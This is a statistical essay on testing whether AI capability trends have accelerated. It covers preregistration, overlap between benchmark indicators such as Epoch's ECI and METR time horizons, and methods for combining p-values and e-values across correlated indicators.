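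Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* against mixing specifications that aren't interchangeable. Two ways of handling an outlier may answer the same question equally well, but estimates for Anthropic's models and for all developers' models answer different questions, so averaging 1.9 with 1.4 would answer neither. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is easier to treat as a multiverse, since most of the assumptions behind it were about equally plausible. A curve showing the ratio under each assumption would be more informative than the two ends of the range.

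A multiverse analysis is now easy to run. dprkay used an AI coding tool to make at least half a dozen versions of METR's chart in a few days. The same tools make it just as easy to try 50 versions and post only the most striking one, so a single reanalysis that contradicts a published figure deserves little weight unless its author shows the other versions.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration removes the forks because the researcher publishes a dated plan before seeing the data and then follows it. This means φ no longer depends on y, so the ordinary p-value is valid again. Preregistration appears to have made a large difference in medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large US-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. In 2000, researchers began to register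 their main outcome in advance. Before then, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on that outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed over those years too, but it's hard to believe that treatments became so much worse.

For AI trends, an analysis plan written today has to apply to models that don't exist yet, because everyone interested has already seen the charts of past data and can't analyse it blind. A result can disappear when it is tested on new data. In *Scientific Utopia II*, Nosek, Spies and Motyl (2012) describe a study of 1,979 people in which political moderates saw shades of grey more accurately than extremists did, with a p-value of 0.01. Before publishing, they repeated the study with 1,300 new participants and the same analysis, and the p-value was 0.59.

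Anthropic's Mythos 5 served this purpose for the steepest of the Mythos Preview slope ratios, although nobody had registered a prediction. A proper test would have stated in advance which scores would confirm the acceleration and which would count against it. The plan below is an example for an analyst registering a test of the ECI frontier on 10 June 2026, the day after the last record in Epoch's list.

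| Decision | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| Claim | The frontier's slope after registration is higher than in the year before |
| Main indicator | The ECI; any other indicator is secondary |
| Models | Public models from any developer that set a record, at their best setting |
| Dates | Public release dates |
| Baseline | The nine records from 10 June 2025 to 9 June 2026 |
| Break date | 10 June 2026, with no search |
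| Lines | Separate, so that a jump alone doesn't count as acceleration |
| Scale | ECI points, with old and new models taken from the same version of the index |
| Timing | One test, after the sixth new record or on 10 June 2027, whichever comes first; no verdict with fewer than four records |
| Errors | A stated allowance for correlation between one model's error and the next |
| Success | One-sided p-value below 0.05 |
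| Failure | A 95% interval for the slope ratio that lies wholly below 1.5 counts as evidence against a large acceleration |

The plan needs the last row because a result that isn't significant might only mean that the test was weak. The analyst can check for this in advance. The nine baseline records rise by 15.9 points a year, with a scatter of about 1.0 point around the line. The later slope must exceed the earlier one by

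t* · s · √(1/A + 1/B),

where s is the scatter, A and B are the values of Σ(t − t̄)² before and after the break, and t* is the critical value, which is about 1.8 here. A is 0.86. Six new records two months apart make B 0.49, so the required rise is 1.80 × 0.98 × √(1/0.86 + 1/0.49), or 3.2 points a year. A later slope of 19, a ratio of 1.2, would be significant. If the true ratio were 1.3, the test would detect it about four times in five.

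After only three new records, B would be 0.056 and the required rise would be 8 points a year. The test could then detect an acceleration only if the frontier were advancing at 24 points a year, one and a half times its old pace, which is why the plan rules out an early verdict. These figures assume independent errors. If successive errors had a correlation of 0.5, the required rise after six records would be about 5.5 points a year instead of 3.2.

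A plan like this has weaknesses. Epoch may change the index, or developers may stop publishing scores, and the analyst will then have to improvise and say so. Someone could register ten plans and mention only the one that worked, unless all ten are on a public registry. The registered test also takes most of a year, so a company deciding whether it has crossed a safety threshold can't wait for the result before acting. But it could write down now which models, baseline and scale it will use the next time it reports a slope ratio.

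## How far the indicators repeat one another

A registered plan protects a single test on a single indicator, but many claims of acceleration rest on several indicators steepening at about the same time. Ten steeper benchmarks are ten separate pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent of one another.

### Why the indicators overlap

The indicators repeat one another partly because the same releases set the records on many of them. GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 all did so on both the ECI and METR's time horizon. If o1 was unusually strong for its date, or came out two months earlier than it might have, all the frontier series that included it moved together.

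Developers also train their models for similar tasks. Epoch AI notes that the three indicators on which it found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This suits them to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. The indicator that didn't accelerate, WeirdML, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have focused less on that setting. A better training method could therefore speed up progress on dozens of maths and coding benchmarks while doing much less for other work.

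Some indicators contain others. The ECI includes OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch's separate maths index also uses both. Epoch also publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics (Math-ECI) and software engineering (SWE-ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, these use subsets of the general index's benchmarks, take each benchmark's difficulty and steepness from the general index, and rise at its overall pace by construction. They can reveal a one-off jump in one domain but can't show whether mathematics has sped up more than software over the long run. Reporting that all three indices have steepened would therefore count one acceleration three times.

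### One general factor and a smaller second one

Researchers measure this overlap with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, and the second does the same for the variation that remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the ECI data explained about half the variation, with positive weights of similar size on the main benchmarks. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. It had positive weights on computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on video understanding and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, while the lowest was GPT-5.

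Other studies find a larger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a share of 79.4% for the first principal component, but warns that a principal component also absorbs noise specific to individual benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation wherever they had complete data. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of about 4 points, so a sixth benchmark usually adds little information.

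The second dimension is small compared with the long-run rise in scores, but not compared with the deviations that decide whether a trend has bent. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general ECI would predict and worse on mathematics, although the mathematics gap was within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's page for the researcher who leads work on the index, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a Math-ECI of 170 and a SWE-ECI of 164 as of September 2026. It gives Claude Fable 5.1 a SWE-ECI of 167, despite a lower general score. GPT-6 Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for reasoning models. The nine baseline records in the registered plan scattered by only about one point around their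 line, so choosing a maths series over a coding series could easily change a verdict.

Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor. Either a single underlying ability drives performance on everything, or the abilities are separate and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A steeper slope on coding benchmarks suggests faster progress elsewhere too if one ability drives everything, but it may only mean that developers moved effort into coding if they have to improve each ability separately.

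### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Most of these figures describe how scores vary together across models. To combine tests for acceleration, an analyst instead needs to know how the errors around each indicator's trend are correlated. An error here is any departure from the trend, whether it comes from a quirk of the test or from a model that really was better than expected for its date.

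Two indicators can have highly correlated scores even when their errors are independent. Suppose each rises by 15 points a year for three years, with models spread evenly over that time and independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. The trend gives the scores a variance of 15² × 3²/12, or about 169, and the errors add 4², or 16. The scores then correlate at 169/185 = 0.91, but the two slopes are still separate pieces of evidence because the errors are independent.

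Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same subject category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates, because models released far apart rank the same way on almost any test.

The correlation between errors is the relevant one because a fitted slope is a weighted sum of scores, with weights that depend only on the dates. If two indicators cover the same models, and each model's errors on the two indicators correlate at ρ but are unrelated to other models' errors, then the errors in the two slopes also correlate at ρ. The same holds for the estimated change of slope at a fixed break date.

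*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. Krakauer fitted a straight line in time to the scores of 19 models on each of five benchmarks, then correlated the residuals. Release dates explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark. Removing that trend lowered the first component's share of the variation only from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71. The 0.71 figure is rough because a straight line leaves any shared curve in the residuals, which raises the correlation, and because many of the 19 models were never at the frontier.

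Krakauer also removed the first component itself. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. That doesn't make the benchmarks independent. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so removing it forces each model's remainders to add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4.

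The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, correlated at about 0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 within a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to differences in model size. Someone studying frontier trends needs the correlation among frontier models, which is the hardest to estimate because there are so few.

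### The effective number of indicators

Suppose n indicators each give an estimate of the change in slope. Each estimate has error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

The average of m independent indicators would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of indicators:

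m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten indicators with ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent ones. If each indicator measures the change in slope with a standard error of 2 points a year, averaging all ten reduces the error only to 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 points if they were independent.

| Correlation between errors | 2 indicators | 5 indicators | 10 indicators | 39 indicators | Upper limit |
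|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 39 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However many indicators the analyst adds, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.6, going from ten benchmarks to all 39 in Epoch's autumn 2025 snapshot gains almost nothing. Adding one indicator whose errors are unrelated to the rest would help far more than adding another 29 similar benchmarks.

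If all the correlations equal ρ, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which is one divided by the effective number of indicators. Under that assumption, Krakauer's 77% makes the five benchmarks equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

That number applies to an average, and an analyst who instead tests every indicator and looks for any significant result needs a different one. With ten one-sided tests at the 5% level, normally distributed errors and ρ = 0.6, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 22%, the same as with between four and five independent tests. The equivalent number is larger here because a false alarm in any one indicator is enough, and each indicator has some noise of its own that averaging would mostly cancel.

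Geneticists face this problem when they test neighbouring genetic variants, which people tend to inherit together. They estimate the effective number of tests from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are the variances of the principal components when every variable has variance 1. For ten indicators with ρ = 0.6, one eigenvalue is 6.4 and the other nine are 0.4. Nyholt (2004), in *A Simple Correction for Multiple Testing for Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Linkage Disequilibrium with Each Other*, proposed

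1 + (n − 1) × (1 − V/n),

where V is the variance of the eigenvalues. Here V is 3.6, so the formula gives 6.8. Li and Ji (2005), in *Adjusting Multiple Testing in Multilocus Analyses Using the Eigenvalues of a Correlation Matrix*, count one for each eigenvalue of at least 1 and add the fractional part of every eigenvalue. That gives 1 + 0.4 + 9 × 0.4 = 5.0.

Neither formula can be right in general, because the equivalent number of independent tests depends on the significance threshold. At a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05, the same ten tests have a 3.2% chance of a false alarm, which corresponds to about 6.5 independent tests.

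Sha and Zhao use a third eigenvalue formula, the participation ratio, which is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1.7 for the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. They recommend using it to spot redundant benchmarks but caution against reading it as a literal count. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) applies the same formula to three families of leaderboards and concludes that language-model evaluations generally have low dimensionality.

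All eigenvalue methods need a reliable correlation matrix. Geneticists often estimate theirs from thousands of people, whereas an AI frontier series has perhaps 15 models. For a table of pure noise with T rows and N columns, Sha and Zhao give the expected participation ratio as TN/(T + N). With 15 models, 39 independent benchmarks would therefore look like about 11 (585/54). An analyst with so few models might do better to try several plausible values of ρ and see whether the conclusion changes.

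### Whether the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other

Epoch AI described the 2024 speed-ups in the ECI and in METR's time horizon as consistent with each other. *METR Time Horizons* raised the concern that the faster doubling of time horizons might come from METR's choice of coding tasks, and turned to the ECI "for a sanity check".

Epoch's data can show how much separate information ECI scores and time horizons contain. The table covers the nine OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5 for which Epoch lists both. The last two columns give each model's distance from a straight line fitted to all nine models, with one line for each indicator. The lines rise by 9.6 ECI points a year and 1.9 doublings of the time horizon a year.

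| Model | Released | ECI | Horizon (minutes) | ECI error (points) | Horizon error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 125.8 | 5.4 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 127.3 | 6.6 | −5.0 | −1.0 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 135.2 | 22 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | Nov 2024 | 129.8 | 9.2 | −8.4 | −1.7 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.3 | 39 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 146.8 | 91 | +4.7 | +0.9 |
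| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 144.9 | 77 | +2.9 | +0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 139.6 | 42 | −5.3 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 137 | +5.0 | +0.9 |

The two indicators' errors correlate at about 0.985, so by the formula for averages the pair is worth 1.01 independent indicators. Part of that correlation could come from a bend that both series share, but models released close together show the same pattern. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b came out two days apart and differ by 10.4 ECI points and 1.7 doublings. o1 and GPT-4o came out a month apart and differ by 12.5 points and 2.1 doublings. Both pairs give about six points per doubling, close to the five that Epoch AI reported when it launched the index.

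The ECI is still a useful check on problems specific to METR, such as errors in measuring how long tasks take people. We can't use it to tell whether a run of strong or well-timed releases made the trend look steeper, because both indicators depend on the same releases.

A more serious objection is that the bend may come from how both scales are built. Each joins older, easier tests to newer, harder ones, and many of the newer tests reward the multi-step reasoning that models from late 2024 onwards were trained to do. If models' general knowledge had always improved by 8 points a year and their reasoning by 16, the slope of an index that relied on knowledge tests until 2024 and reasoning tests afterwards would double, although neither ability had accelerated. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that describing a model's capability with a single number is an oversimplification, and this is one way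 it could mislead.

Some evidence from the ECI supports this objection. In one reanalysis of the index, benchmarks released since 2024 separated strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier benchmarks did. That wouldn't bend the trend by itself, since the ECI estimates a separate steepness for each benchmark, but we would expect it if the newer benchmarks happened to suit the newer models. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML also fits. Krakauer found that the general factor weakened after September 2024, which would fit too, but that result is based on only four models.

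But a change in the mix of tests can't explain everything. OTIS Mock AIME is a single test, and its record rose from 7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 47% with o1-mini less than three months later. That is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, which avoid the flattening of scores near 0% and 100%. A rise that large would have taken more than a year and a half at the pace between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test gives clear evidence of a jump but little evidence about the slope, because GPT-4's score of 1% is too close to zero to pin down the earlier pace. It is also a mathematics test, so the jump may have been limited to the kinds of task that suit reasoning models.

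The timing of the bend in the time horizon counts against the objection. METR's suite combines single-step tasks that take people less than a minute with much longer projects. If the join between them caused the bend, the bend should appear when models' horizons passed about a minute. In Epoch's data, a version of GPT-3.5 has a horizon of 0.6 minutes and GPT-4 has one of 5.4 minutes, so the frontier had passed the join by March 2023, a year and a half before the best-fitting break.

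The difficulty of the tasks supports the same conclusion. Just before the break, the record horizons from GPT-4 to o1-preview all fell between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian's results imply that horizons rise unusually easily. This should have hidden an acceleration in late 2024 rather than created the appearance of one.

The evidence therefore favours a real change in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming. The evidence that progress sped up in all areas is much weaker.

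More complete tables of scores could settle much of this. An analyst could choose one set of tests released before 2024 and another released since, run every model from 2023 to 2026 on both, and estimate a trend from each. If the changing mix of tests caused the bend, each set should give a roughly straight line, with a steeper line for the newer set. If progress really accelerated, both lines should bend at about the same time. METR could make the same comparison by fitting separate trends to its short and long tasks. Tests of work that computers can't easily grade would show whether a speed-up extended beyond the tasks that developers train for most.

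It is hard to check whether a few stable factors explain all the scores, because few tests can separate models across the whole period and developers have withdrawn some older models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had scores for only 23% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their table. Their method can predict the missing scores, but it relies on the assumption being checked. The most informative tests would be those that GPT-4 could partly do and current models still haven't mastered.

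## Combining p-values into one test

An analyst who cares about AI progress as a whole may not need to know which indicators accelerated. Combining the p-values into one test can produce strong evidence from several weak results, even if none of them would be significant after a correction for multiple tests.

The null hypothesis of a combined test, called the global null hypothesis, is that no indicator has accelerated, and the alternative is that at least one has. A significant result therefore shows very little about how many indicators accelerated. Suppose nine indicators have p-values of 0.5, which is no evidence of acceleration, and a tenth has 0.0000001. Fisher's method, the best-known way to combine p-values, gives a combined p-value of 0.001. Likewise, in *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*, which covers a survey of wellbeing in many countries, a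 small combined p-value means that groups differ in at least one country. Identifying which indicators accelerated requires the corrections for multiple tests described earlier, and showing that several did requires a different kind of test.

### Fisher's and Stouffer's methods

The examples below use the same ten invented p-values as before: 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.031, 0.042, 0.060, 0.21, 0.47 and 0.74. Each represents the result of a one-sided test for a steeper slope.

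Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

X² = −2 Σ ln pᵢ.

If a slope hasn't changed, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −2 ln p exceeds a positive value x with probability e^(−x/2). That means −2 ln p has a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom and an average of 2. The sum over n independent indicators, X², has a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom and an average of 2n. For the ten p-values, X² is 64.4, compared with an average of 20 if no slope had changed, and the combined p-value is 0.0000015.

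Stouffer's method converts each p-value into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above zero at which a normal distribution leaves a probability of p in its upper tail. The ten z-scores are 3.09, 2.41, 2.26, 2.07, 1.87, 1.73, 1.55, 0.81, 0.08 and −0.64. Independent z-scores each have a variance of 1, so the sum of n of them has variance n, and the test statistic is

Z = Σ zᵢ / √n.

Here Z is 15.2/√10, or 4.8, and the combined p-value is 0.0000007.

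Both calculations assume independence, which AI indicators plainly lack. Stouffer's method is easy to correct for this. If every pair of z-scores has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is n + n(n − 1)ρ. With ten indicators and ρ = 0.6, the variance is 64, so Z falls to 15.2/8, or 1.9, and the combined p-value rises to 0.029. The same ten p-values that looked like overwhelming evidence are now marginal evidence. The combined p-value would be 0.006 at ρ = 0.3, and 0.038 at the 0.71 that Krakauer found between benchmarks.

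The spread of the ten z-scores gives a rough check on the assumed correlation. If ρ is 0.6 for every pair and no slope has changed, their variance around their own average should be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, but it is 1.3. Either the errors are less correlated than assumed, or the true slopes changed by different amounts, in which case some may have fallen.

Brown adapted Fisher's method to correlated tests in 1975. Correlation leaves the average of X² at 2n but widens its distribution, so Brown replaced the usual chi-squared distribution with a stretched one that has the right average and variance. The variance is 4n plus twice the sum of the covariances between all pairs of −2 ln p. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence*, give a formula for these covariances that Kost and McDermott fitted in 2002 for one-sided tests:

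covariance ≈ 3.263ρ + 0.710ρ² + 0.027ρ³.

At ρ = 0.6 the covariance is 2.22. Ten indicators make 45 pairs, and each pair's covariance counts twice, so the variance is 40 + 90 × 2.22, or about 240, compared with 40 if the indicators were independent. The stretching factor is the variance divided by twice the average of 20, which is 240/40 = 6.0, and the degrees of freedom are 2 × 20²/240 = 3.3. Dividing 64.4 by 6.0 gives 10.7, and a chi-squared variable with 3.3 degrees of freedom exceeds 10.7 with probability 0.018.

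That figure is probably a little too small. Zhang and Wu found that Brown's approximation produces too many false alarms at significance levels below 5%, because matching the average and the variance doesn't determine the shape of the far tail. It is much more accurate at the 5% level. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, simulated tests on 30,910 genes with no relation to the outcome. A version of Brown's method for two-sided tests kept the false alarm rate close to 5% on average, and its rate varied least from gene to gene. Applying the one-sided formula to those tests gave worse results, so an analyst has to know whether the p-values are one-sided or two-sided.

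Cinar and Viechtbauer also tried replacing the number of tests with a smaller effective number computed from eigenvalues. For Fisher's and Stouffer's methods, this failed to bring the false alarm rate near 5%. The adjustment multiplies Stouffer's Z by √(m/n), where n is the number of tests and m is the effective number. For the ten p-values, the effective number that applies to averages, 1.6, gives the correct Z of 1.9. Li and Ji's effective number, 5.0, would give a Z of 3.4 and a p-value of 0.0003, which is nearly a hundred times too small.

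### Methods that need less knowledge of the correlations

Nobody knows the correlations between frontier indicators well, so methods that don't depend on those correlations are useful. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests and here gives 10 × 0.001 = 0.010.

Simes's method, from 1986, takes the smallest value of n × p-value ÷ rank. These values are in the last column of the Benjamini–Hochberg table, and the smallest is 1.0%, so the combined p-value is also 0.010. It is at most α exactly when Benjamini–Hochberg at level α flags at least one acceleration, so Simes's test is valid wherever the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds. Hommel's version, which allows any dependence between the p-values, multiplies the result by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.93, which gives 0.029.

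Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, proposed the harmonic mean, which is the number of tests divided by the sum of 1/p. For the ten p-values, it is 10/1,342, or 0.0075. One can read the harmonic mean almost directly as a p-value because 1/p has a heavy tail. When nothing has changed, 1/p exceeds a large number t with probability 1/t, so a large sum nearly always comes from one enormous term. For the average of n independent terms to exceed t, one of them must exceed roughly nt. Each does so with probability 1/(nt), so the chance that any does is about 1/t. If all the indicators are copies of one another, the chance is exactly 1/t, so correlation matters little when the harmonic mean is small.

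Reading the harmonic mean directly as a p-value slightly overstates the evidence at ordinary significance levels. In Wilson's table for ten tests, the harmonic mean must be at most 0.040 for significance at 5% and 0.0094 at 1%. The example passes both, with an adjusted p-value of about 0.008. According to Vovk and Wang's *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012), the analyst would have to multiply the harmonic mean of ten p-values by about 4.6 to allow for the worst possible dependence between them. That gives 0.034 for the example.

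The Cauchy combination of Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, works in much the same way. It averages tan((0.5 − p)π) over the indicators. With no change in slope, each term follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with extremely heavy tails. The average of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them, and so, trivially, does the average of identical copies. If the average is T, the combined p-value is

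1/2 − arctan(T)/π.

Here T is 42.5 and the p-value is 0.0075. Liu and Xie proved that the approximation holds in the tail for any correlations, provided each pair of test statistics is jointly normal. *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended this result to six common families of joint distributions. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) stresses that both the harmonic mean and the Cauchy combination are valid only in the limit as the significance level approaches zero.

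The Cauchy combination has a weakness with one-sided tests. An indicator that slowed sharply has a p-value near 1, which the method converts into a large negative term. If the last p-value were 0.999 instead of 0.74, the combined p-value would rise from 0.0075 to 0.03, while the harmonic mean would barely change.

Vovk and Wang looked for averages of p-values that are safe under any dependence. Twice the ordinary average is a valid p-value, though the average alone is not. To see why, let q be the probability that the average is at most α/2 when nothing has changed. Over those occasions, each p-value has a mean of at least q/2, because the lowest share q of a uniform variable's values runs from 0 to q. The mean of their average is therefore also at least q/2. Since that average is at most α/2 on those occasions, q is at most α. No factor smaller than 2 works in general.

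Doubling the average p-value loses a lot of power. The ten p-values average 0.16, so the combined p-value is 0.32. Two flat indicators, with p-values of 0.47 and 0.74, contribute three-quarters of the sum. The geometric mean is less sensitive to them, and Vovk and Wang show that multiplying it by e (2.718) makes it valid, which gives 0.11 here. In their simulations, both averages were more powerful than Bonferroni when the tests overlapped heavily, and Bonferroni did best when the tests were nearly independent.

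### Betting against the old trend

P-values are awkward to combine because they are statements about probabilities, and joint probabilities depend on how the tests depend on each other. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, replace them with e-values. An e-value is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the return on a bet of 1 against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet is no better than fair, so a large return is evidence against it. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) uses the term "betting score" for the same idea.

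The chance that an e-value reaches c under the null hypothesis is at most 1/c, since otherwise the expected return would exceed 1. An e-value of 20 therefore guarantees a p-value of at most 0.05. Under the rule of thumb in Vovk's *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* (2020), a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an e-value of only about 3.2, and a p-value of 0.01 to about 10. The 1/c bound is much stricter because it must hold for every possible bet.

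The plain average of several e-values is also an e-value, whatever the dependence between them, because the expected value of an average is always the average of the expected values. Vovk and Wang prove that no other method that treats the e-values alike and works under any dependence can give stronger evidence against the null hypothesis than the average does.

An analyst who has only p-values can convert them to e-values with a function chosen in advance, such as 1/(2√p), whose average over all p-values from 0 to 1 is 1. This function turns 0.001 into 15.8, 0.042 into 2.4 and 0.74 into 0.6. The ten e-values average 3.9. That counts as "substantial" evidence on the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale, which Vovk and Wang quote, but the guaranteed p-value is 1/3.9, or 0.25.

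Independent e-values can be multiplied, like winnings staked again on the next bet, and the product for the ten indicators is about 9,600. Multiplying correlated e-values can greatly overstate the evidence. For example, an indicator with a p-value of 0.05 has an e-value of 2.24, and ten copies of it would give a product of 3,125, even though a p-value that low turns up by chance one time in 20.

E-values can be multiplied even if they aren't fully independent, as long as each new one has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before. This suits a series of model releases. Before each release, the analyst writes down two forecasts of the score, one from the old trend and one from a faster trend. Afterwards, the analyst computes an e-value by dividing the likelihood of the actual score under the faster trend by its likelihood under the old one.

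Suppose the ECI frontier has been rising by 15 points a year and a new record arrives every two months, so the old trend predicts a gain of 2.5 points over the last record. Deviations from this prediction are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The analyst bets on gains of 3.5 points instead, or 21 points a year. If the actual gain is x points above 2.5, the e-value is e^(x − 1/2). The table shows the running product of the e-values in two hypothetical futures, one where every gain is 3.5 points and one where the next record jumps by 5.5 points and later gains return to 2.5.

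| New records | Faster trend | One-off jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 20.1 | 1.0 |

A one-time jump wins a single bet, and losses on later records use up the winnings. With a lasting acceleration, the running product of the e-values takes a year to reach 20. If the old trend has continued, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many models arrive, so the analyst can check it after every release and stop at any time. If each release comes with scores on many benchmarks, the analyst can average the e-values within the release, where the correlations are unknown, and multiply the averages across releases.

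This works only if the forecasts are right. If the old trend was really 18 points a year rather than 15, each bet would have an expected return of 1.65 even with no acceleration, and the guarantee would fail. An old slope fitted to 10 or 15 models could easily be wrong by that much, so the old-trend forecast needs to allow for that uncertainty. It also has to account for how earlier scores help predict the next one. For example, a lucky score is usually followed by a smaller gain.

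### One strong signal or many weak ones

The combined p-value for the same ten results has ranged from less than one in a million to 0.32. Some of this variation comes from the assumed correlation, and the rest from which pattern of results each method is most sensitive to. The table below adds two other sets of ten results. In the first, one indicator has a p-value of 0.001 and the rest have 0.5. In the second, all ten have 0.06, so none is significant alone.

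| Method | Dependence allowed | Original ten | One at 0.001, nine at 0.5 | All ten at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | None | 0.0000015 | 0.16 | 0.00003 |
| Stouffer | None | 0.0000007 | 0.16 | 0.0000004 |
| Brown | Known (0.6 here) | 0.018 | 0.27 | 0.032 |
| Correlated Stouffer | Known (0.6 here) | 0.029 | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| Bonferroni | Any | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.60 |
| Simes | Positive | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
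| Harmonic mean, unadjusted | Mild; small p-values only | 0.0075 | 0.0098 | 0.060 |
| Cauchy | Mild; small p-values only | 0.0075 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| Twice the average | Any | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The Bonferroni, Simes, harmonic mean and Cauchy combination methods depend mainly on the smallest p-value. In the original example, the smallest is 0.001, and its reciprocal makes up three-quarters of the sum of reciprocals in the harmonic mean. Dropping the indicator with that p-value raises the combined p-value from 0.0075 to 0.026. With the correlated version of Stouffer's method, the increase is smaller, from 0.029 to 0.047.

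No method is best for every pattern. In *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) start from Birnbaum's 1954 proof that any reasonable combination method is the most powerful one against some alternative, and work out which alternative suits which method. Stouffer's method is the most powerful when the test statistics are independent and normal and all shift by the same amount. Fisher's gives more weight to the smallest p-values. Reviewers have disagreed about the default. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) reports that Rosenthal favoured adding z-scores, which is Stouffer's method, while Hedges and Olkin leaned towards Fisher's when no particular alternative is in view.

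A broad acceleration in AI progress would steepen most indicators at once, perhaps only modestly, and so would produce many fairly small p-values rather than one tiny one. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) separates problems of this kind, with a few tests and frequent effects, from searches through thousands of tests for a handful of effects. Liu and Xie developed the Cauchy combination for such searches in genetics. If one benchmark steepens while nine stay flat, the cause could also be that developers started training for that benchmark, so a method that reacts strongly to it is poorly suited to a claim about AI as a whole. The correlated version of Stouffer's method fits that claim best, as long as the analyst reports the result for several plausible correlations. If the acceleration is confined to mathematics and programming, the pattern lies between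 frequent and rare effects, and Brown's method is a reasonable compromise.

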